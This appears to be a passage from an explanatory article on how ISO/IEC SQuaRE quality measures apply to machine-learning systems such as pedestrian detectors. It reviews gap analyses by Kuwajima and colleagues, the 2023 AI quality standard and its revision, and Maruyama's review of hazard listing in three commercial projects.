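The tester of the tax program has a list of functions and can tell whether each one works. For a pedestrian detector, both the number of functions and the number that work are unclear. The number of functions is unclear because, as Kuwajima and colleagues point out, pedestrians vary so much that detecting them could be one function or many.

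The score depends on this choice. The invented model reaches the required average of 88% but fails the night-time requirement. A tester who counts detection as a single function gives it a score of 1. A tester who counts day and night detection as two functions gives it 0.5, because one of them fails.

The value of A in the formula is unclear because the formula requires a yes or no for each function, but the detector may find a woman in one photograph and miss her in a slightly brighter copy. A pass mark such as 85% would provide that answer, but pass marks come from a requirements specification, which machine-learning models usually lack. Kuwajima and colleagues suggest repeating the test with small changes to the input so that testers can at least measure how uncertain the answer is.

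### The gap analysis

Kuwajima and colleagues checked all 366 elements in three of the four quality models, leaving out IT service quality because SQuaRE defines no elements for it. For each element, they asked whether each of the four characteristics they had identified in machine-learning models would prevent engineers from measuring it as they do in conventional systems. They found a problem in 20 of the 1,464 combinations, or 1.4%.

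| Quality model | Elements | Missing requirements | Weak robustness | Missing design specification | Low transparency | Affected combinations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Product quality | 179 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Data quality | 126 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Quality in use | 61 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 366 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 20 |

The eight cases of missing requirements include the "total number of required distinct contexts of use", which engineers cannot count without a list of the contexts. The seven robustness cases include counts of failures, because rare failures may not occur while the system is being observed. The other five include the expected time for a modification, because engineers cannot forecast how long retraining will take.

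The preprint's subtotals for product quality add up to 17, but its stated total is 15. The rows for modularity and replaceability each count two affected elements but list only one, so 15 is probably right.

The list of 20 also names three elements twice, which leaves 17 distinct elements, or 4.6% of the 366. Two of these repetitions look like another slip. According to the paper, weak robustness spoils the numerator in measures such as functional correctness, while missing requirements spoil the denominator, but the list gives the numerator both times. If the list matched this explanation, it would contain 19 distinct elements.

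These percentages are a poor measure of how serious the problem is, because every element has the same weight. The number of incorrect functions counts as one element, the same as each of the 43 elements under usability. If the standards committee added 100 elements about screen layout, the share of affected combinations would fall from 1.4% to 1.1%, but the detector would be no easier to assess. The list itself is more informative because it includes the elements for correctness, failure rate and fault tolerance, which are among the first things anyone would want to know about an automatic brake.

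"Affected" also covers several different problems. Nobody can count contexts until someone specifies them. A short test will probably count too few failures, so the testing needs to be longer or better targeted. Redundant components are easy to count, but the count does not show how often they fail at the same time, which needs a separate measure.

The authors also made all 1,464 judgements themselves. A standard check would be to have two people classify the elements separately and compare their answers. The paper by Kuwajima and Ishikawa comes fairly close to this, although Kuwajima was the first author of both papers.

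### Eight changes and four additions

Kuwajima and Ishikawa examined the elements of two quality models, product quality and quality in use, looking for any that were not useful or not applicable to machine learning. They proposed eight changes to existing concepts, labelled A1 to A8. The first three deal with the difficulty of counting functions, tasks and contexts.

A1 is to break up what is being evaluated. A function such as "detect pedestrians" is too large and vague to count, so engineers should split the dataset into partitions, for example by type of pedestrian and weather, and treat each one as a small function. The right split depends on the application, so people who know the field have to help choose it. B then has a definite value, provided everyone agrees on the split before seeing the results.

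A2 is to calculate each count from the right dataset. As in the DENSO paper, Kuwajima and Ishikawa link training data to design and test data to requirements. They add operational data, which records what people do with the product. The measure "tasks completed" belongs to quality in use, so engineers should calculate it from operational data. Under this rule, a supplier could not present a good test score as proof that the product works well in service.

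A3 is to report uncertainty. Even within a small partition, a model will succeed on some examples and fail on others, so Kuwajima and Ishikawa suggest adding indices such as bias and variance to each measure.

A1 makes A3 much more necessary. Suppose a detector finds 90% of pedestrians under every condition. Measured on 500 pedestrians, that rate has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. If the 500 are split into 20 partitions of 25, the margin in each is about 12 points. With a pass mark of 85%, the detector has to find at least 22 of the 25, and it will fail to do so about 24% of the time by chance. Around five of the 20 partitions would then count as incorrect functions, and functional correctness would come out near 0.75, even though the detector's true rate is above the pass mark in every partition. A finer split therefore needs a much larger test set.

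The remaining changes concern things that engineers did not yet know how to measure well. Kuwajima and Ishikawa wanted recommended explanation techniques for monitoring a model (A4), a check on adversarial examples as a new kind of data corruption (A5), a measure of how far a model depends on the components around it (A6), and an estimate of training time before training starts (A7). For complexity (A8), SQuaRE counts the independent paths through the code, but a neural network has only one, so every network gets the same score. They suggested counting parameters, layers or arithmetic operations instead, and measuring robustness as a form of behavioural complexity.

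Kuwajima and Ishikawa made four further proposals, B1 to B4, after comparing SQuaRE with the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an expert group set up by the European Commission published in April 2019. They would add risks to human autonomy (B1) and risks from unfair bias (B3) to quality in use, widen usability into "collaboratability", which would include controllability and explainability (B2), and add privacy to security (B4). They left accountability out of the tree because it concerns the evidence behind every score and isn't a separate quality.

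### Where the two analyses disagree

Kuwajima and Ishikawa found problems with functional completeness, effectiveness (which includes the share of tasks that users complete) and data integrity. The DENSO tables show no affected elements in any of these, but the DENSO researchers counted elements under maturity, fault tolerance, adaptability and replaceability, none of which appear in A1 to A8.

Some of this follows from the questions asked. The DENSO researchers looked for elements that four particular characteristics would make unmeasurable. "Not useful" is a broader category, and it could well include an integrity measure that engineers can still calculate but that doesn't account for adversarial examples.

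The disagreement over functional completeness, which compares the number of missing functions with the number specified, is harder to dismiss. The DENSO researchers decided that engineers cannot strictly define the "functions considered" in functional correctness, yet they accepted the "functions specified" in functional completeness. If nobody can say how many functions pedestrian detection contains, neither number is available, so Kuwajima and Ishikawa's treatment is more consistent. The DENSO paper is more convincing on maturity, where rare failures clearly distort the failure rate.

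With this much disagreement between two papers that share a first author, the figure of 20 looks like one defensible count among several.

### Scoring the specification itself

Kuwajima and colleagues also proposed new measures. Their idea was that engineers should write the requirements in as much detail as they can and then cover what remains with examples. Two of the measures give the share of functions whose preconditions, or whose detailed behaviour, engineers have specified with a structured argument. A third gives the share of the argument's end points that have sample data:

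coverage = end points with sample data / end points that could benefit from sample data

If the argument about a detector has 40 such end points and the team has data for 28 of them, the coverage is 28/40, or 0.7.

Suppose the team redraws the argument in less detail by merging the end points in groups of four. "Child with umbrella, by day" and three similar entries become "pedestrian with umbrella", and ten end points remain. If the 12 gaps are scattered so that every group has some data, all ten end points count as covered and the score rises to 1.0, even though the team has added no photographs. If the gaps fill three whole groups, the score stays at 0.7. Merging groups of equal size can never lower the score.

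A team can therefore improve its result by writing a vaguer argument. The other two measures don't prevent this, because they count a function as specified however shallow its argument is. Kuwajima and colleagues recognised that the level of detail is hard to measure and offered the structured argument only as a proxy. An assessor could make this harder to exploit by approving the argument before the team collects its data and by publishing the number of end points beside the score. The assessor could also require a minimum amount of data for each end point, since one photograph is otherwise enough.

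For rare cases, they suggested measuring the search effort and the number of cases found in a given time. The second measure is ambiguous, because a falling discovery rate may mean that few cases are left or that the team keeps looking in the same places. They also noted that SQuaRE's data quality model covers data inside a product, such as a database of customers' addresses. They wanted separate measures for training and test data, including the quality of labels that people add by hand.

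### The standards for AI quality since 2023

In June 2023, ISO and IEC published *Quality model for AI systems* (ISO/IEC 25059), which extends SQuaRE to AI. Several of its changes resemble what Kuwajima and Ishikawa had proposed.

| Change in ISO/IEC 25059:2023 | Closest proposal from 2019 |
|---|---|
| Functional correctness now allows for an expected error rate | A3 |
| Robustness, under reliability | A5 and A8 |
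| User controllability, under usability | B2 |
| Transparency, under usability and satisfaction | B2, in part |
| Intervenability (an operator can step in to prevent harm), under security | B2, in part |
| Societal and ethical risk mitigation, under freedom from risk | B1, B3 and B4 |
| Functional adaptability (learning from new data), under functional suitability | None |

Some of the matches are loose. ISO/IEC defines transparency as how well appropriate information about a system reaches the people concerned. A company could meet that definition with good documentation but still lack the ability to explain why its detector missed a particular pedestrian, which is closer to what the 2019 paper calls explainability. Splitting up large functions (A1) and the proposals on modularity and training time (A6 and A7) have no counterpart among the changes.

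There is no good evidence that the Japanese work influenced the standard. Natale (2022), in *Extensions of ISO/IEC 25000 Quality Models to the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, described the draft and wrote that quality attributes from "numerous sources" had been useful, but did not credit the Japanese work. A review, *Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), discusses Kuwajima and Ishikawa's paper and notes that some characteristics from researchers' models later entered ISO standards, but does not say whose models. A committee could have taken the ethical additions directly from the European guidelines, which were public.

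The 2023 standard names qualities but gives no formulas. Its companion document, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (TS 25058, 2024), sets no thresholds because these vary from system to system. For functional completeness and functional correctness, it refers engineers to the measures in a SQuaRE standard from 2016. It therefore still recommends measuring correctness as the share of functions that are correct, four years after the DENSO paper explained why neither count in that ratio is clear for a pedestrian detector.

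However, the guidance around the formula has improved. The committee recommends testing on representative data, checking known groups for bias, and continuing to measure correctness in production, which all fits A2. For robustness, it advises engineers to define the normal operating conditions by clear attributes, test beyond them to find the breaking points, and have a backup ready for outputs that are too uncertain. A team that followed this advice would learn a lot about its detector but would still have to decide for itself how many functions to enter in the formula.

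*Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* recommends a method taken from other researchers, in which testers check each requirement many times and count it as fulfilled only if the share of successes passes a threshold set in advance. This gives a yes or no for each requirement, but someone still has to decide whether "finds pedestrians" is one requirement or twenty. The review leaves empirical validation of all its measures to future work.

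Both documents are already under revision. National standards bodies voted on a second edition of 25059 between December 2025 and March 2026. *Quality models for AI systems*, CEN's European listing of the draft, describes three main changes. The draft aligns with newer versions of SQuaRE, adds a quality model for AI services, and introduces environmental sustainability as a sub-characteristic. The alignment also adds safety as a separate characteristic, with sub-characteristics such as hazard warning and fail-safe behaviour. The definitions of functional correctness and robustness are essentially unchanged.

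In June 2026, ISO/IEC's *Quality models for AI systems* listed voting on the draft as closed, and the 2023 edition was still in place. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a page on a software-quality website, has since referred to a final draft. CEN gives July 2027 as the publication date.

The planned replacement for TS 25058, ISO/IEC's *Measurement and guidance for quality evaluation of AI systems*, matters more for the counting problem because it is meant to contain an actual set of quality measures. In June 2026 it was still at an early stage.

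### Listing hazards in three business projects

In *On Best Practice of Quality Management for ML-Based Systems*, Maruyama (2024) doubted that general guidelines alone were enough to manage quality. Customers can rarely say in advance everything they expect, so Maruyama argued that quality managers should list what must not happen, as completely as they can, and then judge how likely and how serious each hazard is. The paper reviews published accounts of three systems in commercial use, and each team had made its list in a different way.

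The first system was a machine tool with a trained component. Its maker used failure mode and effects analysis, a method from fields such as aerospace in which engineers ask what would happen if each part of a machine failed. The maker added prompts from the QA4AI guideline, then worked backwards from the most serious risks to look for other causes.

The second was an online service that supplies health businesses with a statistical model of human body measurements. The team listed hazards for each group of people involved, from those whose data it had used to the final users, and looked closely at medical law.

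The third controls an oil refinery automatically when the flow of raw material changes. Chemical plants already used HAZOP, a method in which engineers ask what would happen if a quantity such as pressure went above or below its set value. The team combined it with a guideline on AI in plant safety based on AIST's general guideline. Ordinary rules keep the valve openings within the range that the HAZOP study allows, whatever the model recommends. This works well because safe valve openings can be expressed as a range of numbers.

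In two of the three projects, a general guideline usefully supplemented a method that engineers in the field already trusted. Maruyama also found the general guidelines awkward to apply directly. Fairness, for instance, is one of the main qualities in AIST's guideline but means little for a machine that makes no decisions about people. The proposed remedy is a collection of worked cases, from which a designer could borrow the methods of a project with similar concerns.

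Three projects are a small sample, and Maruyama co-wrote the published account of the first. The review also does not report how many hazards each method missed, so it cannot show that field-specific lists catch more than a general guideline would. Maruyama acknowledged that there is no formal method yet for listing every hazard, and that the result depends on the imagination of the people making the list.
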